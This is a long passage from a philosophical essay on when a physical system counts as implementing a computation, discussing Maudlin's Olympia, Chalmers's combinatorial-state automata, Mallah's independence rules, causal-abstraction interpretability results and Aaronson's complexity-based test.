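Maudlin asks how little a machine could do while still running the program. To keep the test fair, he forbids certain tricks, such as saying that a rock changes state just by sitting on a table from 12:00 to 12:01 and then from 12:01 to 12:02. He says his argument doesn't rely on the oddness of conscious machinery. For all he knows, water pipes could have toothaches, since he finds it just as hard to understand how neurons can.

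Maudlin starts with an ordinary machine, Klara, that runs the program for a toothache. Klara's memory is a row of water troughs, each storing one bit by being full or empty. From their starting contents, he can work out which trough Klara will visit at each step and what it will do there. He then rearranges the troughs in the order Klara visits them. Where Klara returns to an earlier trough, he places a second trough at the later point in the row and joins the two with a pipe, so that they fill and empty together.

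A simple arm can now make every change to the troughs that Klara would have made. It travels from left to right, filling some from a hose and knocking the plugs out of others. The arm would do this whatever the troughs contained, so it is only replaying one run of the program, not running the program itself. By the second claim, it therefore has no toothache.

Maudlin then supplies the missing responses. At each trough he fixes a float at the level the water should have when the arm arrives. A chain connects the float to a complete copy of Klara, and a wooden block between the gears holds this copy still in the state the program should have reached. If the water level is wrong, the float moves, the chain pulls out the block, and the copy starts running while another chain stops the arm. One more copy, at the end of the row, takes over when the arm has finished. Maudlin calls the whole assembly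 Olympia, after the automaton in a story by E. T. A. Hoffmann.

The same thing can be built for the counter. A strip bearing the numbers 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 moves past a window, and the expected inputs are 1, 0, 1, 1. Each input has a spare counter, stopped at 0, 1, 1 and 2 respectively, which takes over if that input differs from the expected one. A fifth spare, stopped at 3, takes over when the strip runs out. On the inputs 1, 1, 0, 0, the second input is the first to differ, so the second spare takes over, goes from 1 to 2 and stays there for the remaining two inputs. This is what the counter should do, and the device also gets the other fifteen four-input sequences right. On the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, however, none of the spares moves.

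Olympia therefore satisfies the counterfactual condition, and by the first claim it has a toothache whenever it runs on the expected data. But during that run only the arm does anything, while the copies of Klara hang motionless with their chains slack. By the third claim the copies can make no difference to what Olympia experiences, so the arm should have the toothache without them, which contradicts the second claim.

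Maudlin adds two variations with much smaller changes. In one, somebody slips a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy, where it touches nothing. If a float ever released a copy, its gears would now jam, so Olympia no longer satisfies the condition and has no toothache. In the other, the chains slowly rust over many runs. Olympia has a toothache on every run until the chains become too weak to pull out the blocks, and on no run after that, although the arm moves exactly as it always has. He makes a similar point about brains. Suppose two perfect recordings of somebody's brain show the same neurons firing in the same pattern, but a connection that played no part in either episode was cut between the two recordings. A computationalist would apparently have to say that the person might have been conscious during the first episode and not the second.

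Maudlin concludes that running a program is not enough for experience. He allows that computational structure may be necessary, and that a silicon brain may be conscious. He also thinks counterfactuals matter to some extent. In a story by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff, somebody scatters a brain's neurons across the universe and gives each one a cartridge that makes it fire at the right moment. A computationalist can say that the scattered brain no longer runs the program, because each neuron would fire whatever the others did. Maudlin accepts this answer but thinks the causal connections active at the time must matter as well.

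### Deleting the branches that a run doesn't use

Bishop reaches a stronger conclusion with a simpler argument. He imagines a robot that supposedly sees a red square because of the program it runs. The square stays in front of the camera throughout, so the program takes the same branches on every run. Bishop deletes the unused branches one at a time, rerunning the robot after each deletion, until only a single sequence of steps is left. He calls the original robot R1 and the final one R2.

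R2 goes through a fixed sequence of states, which a simple counting machine can match using Putnam's construction. If the counterfactual condition were right, the robot's experience of red would have to change somewhere between R1 and R2. But each robot differs from the one before it only in lacking some instructions that neither would have carried out. Bishop finds it implausible that these unused instructions could affect what the robot sees, and concludes that R1 and R2 have the same experience. He argues that if R1 is conscious, so is any open physical system.

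The argument uses the form of Chalmers's fading qualia argument against him. Chalmers's reply, as Bishop reports it, is that the cases differ because replacing neurons with chips preserves the system's sensitivity to its input, while deleting branches removes it. Bishop answers with a robot whose camera connection breaks, leaving the image of a red square stuck in its memory. The robot is no longer sensitive to the world, but its program is intact and reads the same numbers as before, so it should have the same experience, like a person hallucinating something red.

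That answer doesn't seem to meet the objection. The robot with the broken camera would still respond differently if somebody changed the image in its memory, just as the paralysed person's brain would respond to stimulation of the visual cortex, but R2 would not. The deletion argument on its own is much harder to resist, because the functionalist has to say which unused instruction mattered. But even if deletion is harmless, Bishop gets from R2 to a rock only by also assuming that the sequence of states is all that R1, R2 and a counting machine need to have in common. Somebody could accept the deletions and still think that how one state produces the next matters.

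### Replayed and cached emulations

The dispute has an ethical side, which a puzzle from an online forum brings out in five scenarios:

- **A.** Somebody scans John Smith's brain, tortures him, and then restores his mind and body to their earlier condition.
- **B.** Somebody scans his brain and runs a detailed simulation of it undergoing ten seconds of torture, over and over.
- **C.** Somebody saves every step of that simulation on a disk, and then loads the steps into memory one after another, each overwriting the last.
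- **D.** As in C, but with each step encrypted and the key lost.
- **E.** As in D, but with a one-time pad, a random key as long as the data, so that without the key the stored steps are indistinguishable from random numbers.

A is clearly wrong, and E amounts to writing random numbers into a computer's memory, which seems harmless. So either A isn't wrong, or there is a moral difference between two neighbouring scenarios. Scenario C is not a wildly remote possibility, though ten seconds of John Smith would take up 1.2 million terabytes, assuming about 120 trillion synapses, one byte for each and a thousand steps per second.

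The counterfactual condition separates B from C, because a change to one step in B would alter all the later ones, whereas in C the next step would still load from the disk unchanged. Many people find this the natural place to draw the line. They say that any torture happened when the computer first worked out the steps, so loading them again adds nothing.

The line is harder to defend if the computer mixes the two methods. At each step it could choose at random whether to compute John Smith's next brain state from the present one or read a saved copy, so that about half the steps would satisfy the condition. It could also read saved states for some regions of the brain and compute the rest. The sequence of states would be the same in every case. It is hard to believe that a pain could start and stop as the computer switches methods, and no easier to say what proportion of the steps must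 be computed for a pain to occur.

There may be undetectable facts about who is suffering, so the fact that nobody can detect the difference is not a strong objection by itself. Someone who thinks only computed steps matter could treat starting the mixed program like a game of Russian roulette. A more serious problem is that a small change can make reading a saved copy satisfy the condition. The computer could first check whether the present state and input match those on file, then use the saved answer if they do and compute the next state if they don't. It would then respond correctly to every input. This is an ordinary way to save computing time, and Olympia works in essentially the same way. On a run where every check succeeds, the part of the program that can simulate a brain does nothing.

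### Whether idle parts can matter

*Re: Implementation*, a mailing-list post, argues that Maudlin assumes what he needs to prove, because he gives no evidence that experience depends only on present activity. The post grants that this is probably true of human brains but says it is clearly false of Olympia, because of the lengths Maudlin goes to in designing it. The objection has some force, since anyone who accepts the counterfactual condition is already committed to thinking that idle parts can matter, and won't regard the third claim as neutral.

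But Maudlin offers some support for the claim by noting that pains start and stop at definite times, and that stimulating a region of the brain produces an experience at that time. He also warns that computationalists use similar intuitions when they argue for silicon minds by gradual replacement. Somebody who says that an untouched piece of metal can end a toothache has less right to find it incredible that a chip could do the same. Chalmers's version of the replacement argument is less vulnerable to this objection because it preserves all the counterfactuals, but it relies on the same kind of intuition. In his 1996 paper, Chalmers says only that Maudlin's argument needs separate treatment.

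A different response is that idle parts help determine which process is going on. A thermostat in a room that stays at the right temperature all day never switches the heater on, but it regulates the room only if its wire to the heater is intact. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, describes a machine that multiplies numbers and happens to receive only pairs that include a zero. Its output is always 0, so only its idle parts distinguish it from a machine that can output nothing else. She says that Maudlin's reasoning would also make a computational theory of multiplication impossible, which is absurd.

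She says his mistake comes from confusing carrying out a particular calculation with running a program. The calculation depends only on what is happening now, while running the program also depends on what would happen with other inputs. But she thinks experience depends only on the calculation. She accepts that the arm by itself has the experience, although it is not a "conscious system", and that leaves blowing about in her garden would have an experience if they briefly fell into the configuration of her brain on waking. This saves a form of computational theory by giving up the counterfactual condition as a test for experience, and anyone who adopted it would have little reason to deny that a recording of Vera feels something. The comparison with multiplication is also less helpful than it looks. Whether a machine is "multiplying" can depend on parts that never move without causing a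 problem, but a toothache is supposed to be there or not there while the machine runs.

Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, tries to keep both the computation and Maudlin's intuition. He understands implementation in terms of dispositions, which are properties a material has even when nothing triggers them. A sugar lump on a dry shelf is soluble because of what it is made of, and a circuit receiving one voltage is likewise already disposed to respond differently to another. Klein argues that the activity of computing depends entirely on changes in these intrinsic properties, so no extra structure is needed and a system can run a program on some possible inputs but not others.

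This looks like the most promising reply. Deleting an unused branch of Bishop's robot doesn't change the dispositions of the working circuits, and a rusting chain elsewhere shouldn't matter either. The drawback is that the condition no longer covers every input. It needs some limit to keep it from covering only the one run that took place, because a recording would pass that test. Klein's emphasis on the implementing material suggests looking at what the working parts are disposed to do, and paying less attention to how many inputs the whole system could handle.

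### Devices that never go off

Koons and Pruss use idle machinery to remove the right counterfactuals from a system, whereas Maudlin uses it to supply them. They imagine a person wearing a bomb that would explode if she received a certain input while in a certain mental state. This never happens, but if it did, the bomb would stop her from going into the appropriate next state. By the counterfactual condition, then, she doesn't implement the model of her own mind. They think it obvious that a bomb that never goes off cannot deprive her of a mind.

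The counter shows how strict the condition is. Suppose the eight-stop wheel from earlier carries an explosive charge that goes off if the wheel is at stop 6 and the input is 1. On the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, the wheel gets no further than stop 3, so the charge never goes off. But the wheel now passes only fifteen of its sixteen checks, so under a literal reading of the condition it was not running the counter at all.

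Koons and Pruss answer three ways of relaxing the condition. The first is to ignore interference from outside, but a fatal disease inside the body would have the same effect as the bomb. The second is to assume that the person survives to the next moment, but a standby manipulator doesn't need to kill her. He has a script for her thoughts and would immediately push her back if she departed from it. She follows the script of her own accord, so he never acts. Yet the model's account of how she would have responded to other inputs is almost entirely false, because he would have put her in the scripted state whatever the input. The third is to require only what *normally* happens, but injury or illness can leave part of a brain rarely or never doing what it should, and the manipulator also changes what is likely.

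Chalmers allows that the condition might exclude extraordinary circumstances or hold only in most situations. That would probably handle the case of the single charge on the wheel. It is less clear that it would handle the case of the manipulator, who interferes with almost every alternative.

Koons and Pruss conclude that functionalists should talk about causal powers, which they take to be real features that belong to a thing's nature and are directed towards certain effects. A glass wrapped in thick padding is still fragile, although it wouldn't break if dropped, and the woman's brain likewise keeps its powers while the manipulator stands by. They admit that this version of functionalism would be neither reductive nor physicalist, which many functionalists will find unacceptable. But one can accept the point about the padded glass without the rest of their metaphysics, and it supports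 Klein's suggestion that the condition should be about what the working parts are disposed to do. We still have to decide which parts belong to the carrier, because Olympia's spare copies pass the test only if they are counted as parts of it, and the woman passes only if the manipulator is not.

### The verdict on the six cases

Taken literally, the counterfactual condition classifies the six cases as follows.

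| Case | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Running emulation | Passes, unless some standby device would interfere |
| Recording played back | Fails, because the next state would be the same whatever the input |
| Clock | Fails for a model with inputs; with a dial, passes for any model without them |
| Idle object, with the input history | Passes if the object or the extractor keeps the history |
| Encrypted emulation, key lost | Passes, because losing the key changes nothing about how the machine would respond |
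| Nothing physical | Fails if every state of the model must have a physical counterpart; otherwise passes vacuously |

The verdict on the recording is the most useful of these. However, Olympia shows that a recording would pass if somebody attached enough spare machinery, and it is doubtful that the machinery would make it feel anything. The verdict on the idle object is the hardest to accept, because a stone that only collects scratches has the right response to everything Vera could see or hear, as long as it has room for another scratch.

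## Testing whether the parts and causes match

The scratched stone passes the counterfactual condition because that condition treats each state of the model as a single block. But a brain has billions of neurons, and each one directly affects only some of the others. Functionalists can therefore be stricter and require that every component of the computation have its own physical counterpart, and that these counterparts affect one another in the way the rule requires.

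### The counter as two bits

In binary, the counter's four states are 00, 01, 10 and 11. If we call the left digit "high" and the right digit "low", the eight-entry table reduces to two lines:

new low = low XOR input

new high = high XOR (low AND input)

XOR gives 1 if its two values differ and 0 if they match. AND gives 1 only if both values are 1. So on input 1, the low bit always flips, and the high bit flips only if the low bit was 1, like carrying a digit in addition. On input 0, nothing changes. This is the same counter as before, but the description now includes which bit depends on which.

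Two wheels can implement a two-bit counter, each with one stop for 0 and one for 1. Input 1 turns the low wheel. When the low wheel goes from 1 back to 0, it also turns the high wheel, as in a car's odometer. Someone could lift out either wheel and reset it without disturbing the other, and the pair would count correctly from the new state.

The eight-stop wheel can't run this version, although it passed all sixteen checks for a counter with undivided states. Its position determines both bits, so neither bit has a part of its own. The clock has the same problem. Its ticks are now read as 00, 01, 01, 10 and 11, but the extractor gets both digits from the position of one hand. A real clock contains many gears, but both bits must respond to the input, and none of the gears does. An idle object falls even further short, because it has no part that could change while another stayed the same.

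The scratched stone looks more promising because it has many separate scratches. Suppose one region of the stone stands for the low bit and another for the high bit. The low bit depends on whether the number of 1s so far is odd, so changing any scratch from 0 to 1 would change it. The low bit's region must therefore contain every scratch, leaving no scratches for the high bit's region.

Somebody could try to avoid this by scratching each input onto two stones, A for the low bit and B for the high bit. The pair would give the right answer after every real history, but the parts also have to work in new combinations. Suppose A records a single 1 and B is blank, so the pair reads as 01. On input 1, the counter should go to 10. A now has two 1s, which read as a low bit of 0, and B has one, which reads as a high bit of 0. The pair reads as 00 instead of 10 because the marks on A can't affect B,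 so the digit isn't carried.

### Chalmers's combinatorial-state automata

Chalmers builds this demand into his combinatorial-state automata, or CSAs. A state of a CSA is a list [S1, ..., Sn], and each component of the list can take finitely many values. For each component, the rule gives a function from the whole old list and the input to that component's new value, though in practice the value often depends on only a few neighbouring components. Inputs and outputs can be lists too. A physical system implements a CSA if it meets three conditions:

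- Its internal state divides into physical substates [s1, ..., sn], each belonging to a distinct region of the system.
- A mapping takes the physical substates of each region onto the values of the matching component, and similar mappings cover inputs and outputs.
- For every transition in the rule, if the system were in substates that map to the old list and received the matching input, this would cause it to enter substates that map to the new list and to produce the right output.

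An ordinary finite automaton can compute anything a finite CSA can, since we can always rename each list as a single state. But the CSA is much harder to implement. A model with 100 two-valued components has about 10^30 possible states, and the regions have to behave correctly in all of them.

The requirement for distinct regions is essential. Without it, we could say that the eight-stop wheel's low bit is 1 at the odd stops and its high bit is 1 at stops 2, 3, 6 and 7, and the wheel would pass, as would anything else that ran the undivided counter. But the requirement is probably too strict. Computers with virtual memory move data to wherever there is free space and use pointers to keep track of it, so a component may have no fixed region. Chalmers suggests either a more flexible kind of independence or a two-stage definition, in which the computer implements a larger CSA that includes the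 pointers and has some purely mathematical relation to the original. He doesn't choose between them, although Vera's emulation would almost certainly run on a machine with virtual memory.

The definition also lets in some systems that it shouldn't. Suppose that at every step each of two regions copies the contents of both and adds the latest input. Each region then records everything that determined the counter's new state, so the extractor can read the correct bit from it even if somebody has put the regions into a new combination. But the regions grow quickly. One that starts with one mark has three after one step and seven after two, and in fewer than 300 steps it has more marks than the observable universe has atoms. Chalmers calculates that with three components the regions grow by a factor of about 5 × 10^47 in 100 steps, and that a system standing in for a brain would fill the universe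 within a fraction of a second.

He concludes that no physically possible system could pass for a mind in this way. He still wants to exclude such systems because they seem to lack the right causal structure. He suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but doesn't work out what would count as uniform.

The philosopher Curtis Brown objects that finite CSAs without inputs still have trivial implementations very like the ones they were meant to avoid. He also argues that a CSA represents algorithms poorly because it can perform any computation in a single step. This second objection matters for Vera because a description that lets every component depend in any way on the whole previous state puts little limit on how the computation is carried out. Requiring local dependencies wherever the rule has them would help.

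### What one part may reveal about another

False implementations don't have to be astronomically large. Mallah's *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations* describes a weighing scale that "checks" for prime numbers. Each weight is twice as heavy as the one before and has its own spot, so the pointer's position shows exactly which weights are present. The extractor can then read each position as "prime" or "not prime". A weight's presence can even stand for 1 in one spot and 0 in another, so an empty scale can "compute" that seventeen is prime.

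A scale can run one step of the counter in the same way. A 1-gram weight stands for the low bit, a 2-gram weight for the high bit and a 4-gram weight for the input, and the scale drives two separate dials that both show the total.

| Total in grams | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dial, read as new high | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second dial, read as new low | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

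Every component has its own region, and the readings are correct for every combination of weights. But the scale only adds the weights, and the rest of the computation is in the table. There are 65,536 possible rules for two bits and an input, and we could fit the same scale to any of them by changing the table's bottom two rows.

Mallah blames this on how much information each part carries. He proposes two rules for what he calls basic independence:

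- The physical state that stands for a component must not reveal the earlier values that determined it, except as far as the component's own value reveals them.
- It must not reveal the present values of the other components.

The first dial breaks the first of these rules. When it points to 5 grams, we can tell that the high bit was 0 and that the low bit and the input were both 1, whereas the value "new high = 1" is compatible with four combinations of the old bits and the input. A high wheel at 1 is compatible with the same four, so the two-wheel counter passes. The rules also exclude the clock with a dial, the pair of scratched stones and the copying machine, because they all keep information that a real bit would discard.

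Real hardware is never this simple, since the exact voltage in a memory cell might depend slightly on the cell's past. Mallah allows us to divide the voltages into non-overlapping ranges and ignore differences within each range. Doing the same for the scale doesn't solve its problem, because if we group 2 and 3 grams together, we can still tell that the input was 0.

Mallah doesn't want the definition to depend on space, partly because in quantum physics many particles share one wavefunction. His alternative uses the labels that a system's variables already have. If exactly one of four lamps in a square is lit, its row could be the high bit and its column the low bit. Both bits depend on the same four lamps, but this is allowed because swapping the columns doesn't change the row. Four lamps in a line have no rows and columns, so under this approach they couldn't serve as two bits in the same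 way. It seems odd that the arrangement of the lamps should matter so much if the wiring is the same. Mallah partly answers this worry by letting the structure of a legitimate computation's rule supply new labels, though he adds that one must then check that the exception doesn't admit trivial systems.

Vera's emulation would also be a computation inside another computation. Her model neurons would be part of a program, which might run on a simulated machine, which would run on transistors. Under what Mallah calls the simulation principle, a physical system that implements one computation also implements any computation that the first one implements. To check whether the first computation implements another, we treat its states as physical states and its rule as a law of physics, then apply the same test again. Without some such principle, no ordinary program could be an upload. The principle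 follows from the simple definition of implementation. Under Mallah's stricter definition, it holds automatically only if the labels at each level come from the level below. When he relaxes this requirement, he has to add the principle as a separate rule.

A stricter test must still account for devices that could intervene but never do. Mallah considers a computer with a monitor that would force it back to a script if it strayed, much like Koons and Pruss's manipulator. He leaves the monitor out of the carrier and treats its possible actions as inputs that happened to change nothing. The computer still counts as running a closely related computation, and presumably has the same experience. This seems right for the monitor, but he offers no general way to tell when two computations are related closely enough.

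Mallah must also answer Bishop, who argues that deleting unused instructions can't change what a robot experiences. Mallah imagines removing a brain bit by bit while, by luck, the remaining part keeps getting exactly the signals it would have received. That part works normally, so the person never notices a change, but eventually too little brain is left to think. Experience must therefore be able to shrink without the person noticing, and Bishop's deletions may remove experience. But Chalmers's replacement argument then fails for the same reason, and a functionalist loses one of the main grounds for thinking that Vera's emulation feels anything.

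### Carvings and integrity

Shiller describes the problem more generally. On his "satisfaction account", a functional organisation is a set of claims with blank labels, such as "if part A is in state X, part B is in state Y and input C arrives, then A goes into state U". A *carving* divides a system into parts and specifies when each part counts as being in each state. The system implements the organisation under that carving if the labels can be filled in so that all the claims are true. The crucial question is which carvings to allow. An unrestricted account would permit parts at least as strange as the philosophers' "incar", a car that exists only while it is in a garage.

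He tests the unrestricted account on several systems that could each satisfy every claim about a human brain:

- In the China Brain, which comes from the philosopher Ned Block, each citizen of China plays one neuron and signals to others by radio.
- In the Neural Anthology, a publisher prints a yearly atlas of a brain's state, and the editors work out each edition from the last.
- The Brain Pointer is an arrow that a computer moves along a wall of frozen brains, one for every possible brain state.
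- The Number Mapper holds a whole brain state as one enormous number and looks up the next number in a table.
- The Mirror Grid is a set of numbered mirrors facing another mirror, so that each cell's reflection comes to contain the history of the entire grid.

Shiller thinks it plausible that none of these is conscious, but some are better objections to the parts test than others. The citizens in the China Brain are separate parts that affect one another, and Chalmers already accepts that a crowd could have a mind. The Number Mapper has no separate parts for separate neurons. The Mirror Grid is close to the copying machine, with reflections doing the copying.

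Shiller surveys constraints that would exclude particular cases. *Contiguity* requires the material of each part to be connected, which rules out the China Brain. *Separateness* requires that parts share no material, which rules out the Number Mapper. *Independence* requires that we can locate each part without knowing the states of the others, which rules out the Brain Pointer. It would probably rule out Maudlin's Olympia too, because the current state may be in the row of troughs or in one of the spare machines, depending on whether a float has moved. But virtual memory also seems to violate independence, and Shiller warns that a human brain might violate any of the three constraints.

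A *naturalness* constraint would exclude parts or states that have nothing physically in common. In the Number Mapper, for example, the numbers that count as "this neuron is firing" share no pattern. But naturalness comes in degrees, which makes it harder to answer Chalmers's earlier doubt about drawing an objective line.

Another proposal is the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account. As Shiller presents it, a mechanism computes when it processes states according to a rule that doesn't depend on the material, and does so because that is its purpose. A heart's purpose is to pump blood because evolution selected it for pumping, and a hammer's is to drive nails because somebody made it for that. The stone doesn't have the purpose of counting, so on this account it isn't counting. The proposal is attractive as a way to say which objects are computers, but it is less convincing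 for experience. An exact copy of Vera's brain that formed by chance in empty space would have no purposes, yet it seems strange to deny that it could feel pain. It is also easy to give an object a purpose, as Vera's engineer did when he intended his brick to run her.

Shiller concludes that all these proposals are attempts to require *integrity*, meaning that the material that settles what a part is, and which state it is in, must form a coherent unit. He doubts that any single constraint will ensure this. The idea is awkward to apply to ordinary computers. Neurons stimulate each other directly, but a number in memory does nothing until a processor fetches it, changes it and puts it back. The same bits may be text or a connection strength depending on which program uses them. If several processors share the work, which one will handle the next layer of a network may not be settled until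 that layer is due to run. Shiller is ambivalent about how much most of these features matter, but thinks they make current computers unsuitable for building *unambiguously* conscious systems. So a demand for integrity strong enough to exclude every odd way of carving up a system might also exclude Vera's emulation while it is still running on an ordinary machine.

### Testing the match by intervening

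Researchers who study neural networks face a practical version of the same problem, because a trained network usually spreads each piece of information over many neurons, so no single region stands for it. They look for a match by changing the network and checking the effects, using the definition of implementation that Geiger and colleagues adopt. This definition is based on *causal abstraction*, which requires changes to the network to have the same effects as the corresponding changes to the algorithm.

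We could test the two-wheel counter by running it on two different histories, moving the low wheel's setting from one run into the other, and checking that the next state is right for the combined settings. The pair of scratched stones fails this test. To test a network, a researcher first applies an *alignment map*, a reversible function that redescribes a layer's activity in new coordinates. She replaces some coordinates with their values from another run, reverses the map, and lets the network continue. The score is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm would give.

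Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove the theorem mentioned earlier, which makes this test trivial if any alignment map is allowed. Its full assumptions are:

- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all finite strings of text can.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activity.
- At every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activity that would produce it without a tie.
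- The network is big enough to give every variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer to every input.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task matches the network perfectly, for all interventions that use values some run could produce.

The proof resembles Chalmers's copying machine. There are more real numbers than patterns of activity that can occur, so the map can give each pattern its own value on every coordinate. Each coordinate then identifies the complete state of the layer. When the researcher mixes coordinates from two states, they get a combination that no ordinary input produces. The map can send that combination to any unused pattern of activity, and is defined to use one that leads to the algorithm's answer. Nothing has to grow, because a single real number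 can hold unlimited information. Mallah's rules would exclude the construction, since each coordinate reveals all the others.

Experiments suggest that the result matters in practice, even though no physical network has infinitely precise neurons. Sutter and colleagues trained a small three-layer network on the earlier task of comparing two pairs of objects. With linear maps, the match to the expected algorithm became much worse in the third layer, but with nonlinear maps it was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex map scored over 80% even on an untrained network with random weights.

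They then used Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Each model was given a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and had to supply the recipient's name. The algorithm under test keeps track of the order in which the names appear. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but nonlinear maps scored 100% on untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly from the start. Linear maps came close only once training was complete. An untrained network that can't do the task is surely not running an algorithm for it, so most of the apparent match must have come from the nonlinear maps themselves.

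The earlier point from Geiger and colleagues that such maps are hard to learn is consistent with the results for one of the algorithms, but not with the near-perfect scores for the others. That algorithm copies the first object into a variable, and every kind of map scored about 50% for it.

More importantly, they argue that even an unrestricted match gives a researcher real control over the network. Every change to the algorithm's variables corresponds to some operation on the network, and she can alter one variable while leaving the others alone. They illustrate this with a small circuit for the task with two pairs. One component records whether the left pair matches, and another computes the final answer directly from all four objects. No component records whether the right pair matches, but we can define that variable by comparing the two components, and the circuit then implements the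 algorithm. To set the left-pair variable by hand, however, an engineer has to fix one component and rewire the other. This is a reasonable account of control, but it no longer requires each variable to have its own part, since a variable's counterpart is now a procedure for rebuilding the machine.

Geiger and colleagues grant that many people will feel the circuit isn't really running the algorithm. They attribute this to the same interest in prediction that leads them to favour simpler translations, and the evidence supports them here. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on sentences with names that hadn't appeared in training, the scores were low, which suggests that the maps had partly memorised the names. A similar check would detect an extractor fitted to one hour of Vera's life. But it wouldn't detect the engineer's reading device, because that contains the entire model of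 her brain and would handle new inputs perfectly.

### How the six cases fare

| Case | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Running emulation | Passes if parts may move around in memory and one computation may run inside another; doubtful if every part needs strong integrity |
| Recording played back | Fails, because changing a bit in one frame has no effect on the next frame |
| Clock | Fails for the two-bit counter, with or without a dial; Brown's objection leaves the verdict less secure for models without inputs |
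| Idle object, with the input history | Fails, because the bits have no separate parts, or the parts go wrong in new combinations |
| Encrypted emulation, key lost | Passes Chalmers's test if each component has its own encrypted counterpart; doubtful if physical states must be natural |
| Nothing physical | Fails, because there are no regions to serve as parts |

This test rules out the idle object, which the counterfactual condition could not do. Ruling out the weighing scale as well requires something like Mallah's limits on information, because requiring separate regions is not enough. The stricter test also counts against the running emulation, since an ordinary computer stores its parts in changing locations and uses a processor to carry out every operation on them.

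## Testing how much of the computing the feature extractor does

Vera's engineer was able to replace her computer with a brick because nothing limited how much work he could move into the reading device. One remedy is to measure that work. If producing Vera's states from the brick takes as much time and memory as producing them with no brick at all, the brick isn't running her.

### Aaronson's waterfall

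Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, proposes a test of this kind for the waterfall that supposedly plays chess. The argument he wants to defeat starts with a set of possible starting states, say a thousand. If the laws of physics are reversible, they take each starting state to a different final state. We can number the starting states from 1 to 1,000 and choose any rule that shuffles these numbers. If the rule takes 1 to 417, we label the final state that follows from starting state 1 as "417", and label the other final states in the same way. The waterfall then "computes" the rule, which could represent a chess program. The labels are right for all thousand starting states, not just for a single run.

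Aaronson asks how a chess player could use the waterfall to choose a move. She would need a *reduction*, an efficient way of solving one problem with the help of something that solves another. For example, a machine that squares numbers can help her multiply x and y, because xy is a quarter of the difference between (x + y)^2 and (x - y)^2. The machine does real work, since she only has to add, subtract and divide by 4, which is easier than multiplying. With the waterfall, she would have to turn a chess position into a starting state, let the water fall, and turn the final state into a move. But she can't match the waterfall's states to the right positions and moves without working out the moves herself.

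A carrier makes a computation easier if it saves steps or memory. Complexity theory mostly studies how the need for these resources grows with the size of the problem, n. By its usual standard, a procedure is efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than a polynomial such as n^2, and inefficient if it grows exponentially, like 2^n. This classification stays the same for almost any ordinary choice of machine and coding.

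Aaronson conjectures that for any chess program that uses the waterfall, there is an equally good program that doesn't and that needs similar time and memory. He has no proof, and says the details would depend on the physics of waterfalls and on how we write their states as strings of bits. The conjecture could conceivably be false, since waves on water can help a very simple classifier compute XOR, and moving water might also save a chess program a little work. If it did, the waterfall would be contributing something to the chess, and it would be correct for the test to give it some credit.

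### What the counter's carrier saves

If the four-state counter runs on a wheel with four stops, the extractor needs a table of four labels and can find the counter's present state with one lookup, however long the run has been. If the carrier is an idle stone, the extractor has to apply the eight-entry rule to every input and store the result each time, exactly as it would if there were no stone.

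| | Wheel | Idle stone | No object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table the extractor needs | 4 labels | 8-entry rule | 8-entry rule |
| Memory kept between inputs | None | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Lookups to find the state after 1,000 inputs | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Lookups the carrier saves | 999 | 0 | 0 |

Counting the 1s works just as well without the stone, so this shortcut doesn't support the claim that the stone computes. Scratching the inputs onto the stone means only that the extractor doesn't have to store them, and a clock means only that it doesn't have to keep time.

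The comparison also rules out the weighing scale, which passed the test for separate parts. Reading the new high bit from its dial takes an eight-entry table, and anyone who knew which weights were on the scale could get the bit from an equally large table without the dial. Since the scale doesn't make the table any smaller, we can reject it without Mallah's limits on what one part may reveal about another.

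### Limits on the extractor

Complexity theorists faced a similar difficulty when they tried to identify the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time, meaning those to which all the others reduce. If the reduction may itself use polynomial time, every problem qualifies, because the reduction can solve the original problem without using the one it reduces to. Theorists therefore use weaker reductions, such as ones whose working memory grows only with the logarithm of the input's size. They believe, but have not proved, that this is too little memory to solve every problem in the class. Aaronson concludes that a claim to have found chess in a waterfall is empty unless a machine too weak to solve either problem can translate between them.

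For the counter, the extractor would have to be very weak, since two bits of memory are enough to do all the counting. An extractor with no memory and a small fixed table could read the wheel but not the idle stone. It could read a scratched stone by looking up the whole list of scratches, but the table would roughly double with each further input. Vera's extractor could be much more powerful. With a gigabyte of working memory, it could report on her neurons one at a time from a running computer, but it almost certainly couldn't run her, since one brain state takes 120 terabytes by the earlier estimate.

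The philosopher Jeff Buechner defends a related restriction, that an interpretation is admissible only if it is consistent with theorems about computability and complexity. In his dissertation, *A Critical Examination of Hilary Putnam's Refutation of Computational Functionalism* (2003), he argues that triviality arguments conflict with these theorems. Hensel and Miłkowski (2014) explain one such conflict in *Jeff Buechner, Gödel, Putnam, and Functionalism*, a review of the book in which he develops this argument. If any mapping from physical states to the steps of a computation were enough to implement it, every mathematical function would take the same time to compute, but complexity theory shows that some take far longer than others. Buechner also argues that another version of the triviality argument contradicts the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how briefly something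 can be described.

A defender of loose mappings could reply that they don't contradict any theorem, because the theorems are about how many steps a machine takes, not how fast a rock could "answer" with an unlimited extractor. That reply seems correct, but a defender who makes it concedes that the rock isn't computing in the sense that complexity theorists study. Complexity theorists already have to watch for codings that hide work. Boker and Dershowitz discuss the problem of finding a route through a network that visits every point once. If the input lists the points in the order of such a route, it already contains the answer. They propose counting the work of generating the inputs as well as the work of computing with them. If we count the work of producing the waterfall's labels in the same way, we have to include all the computation needed to play the chess.

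### Weighting interpretations by simplicity

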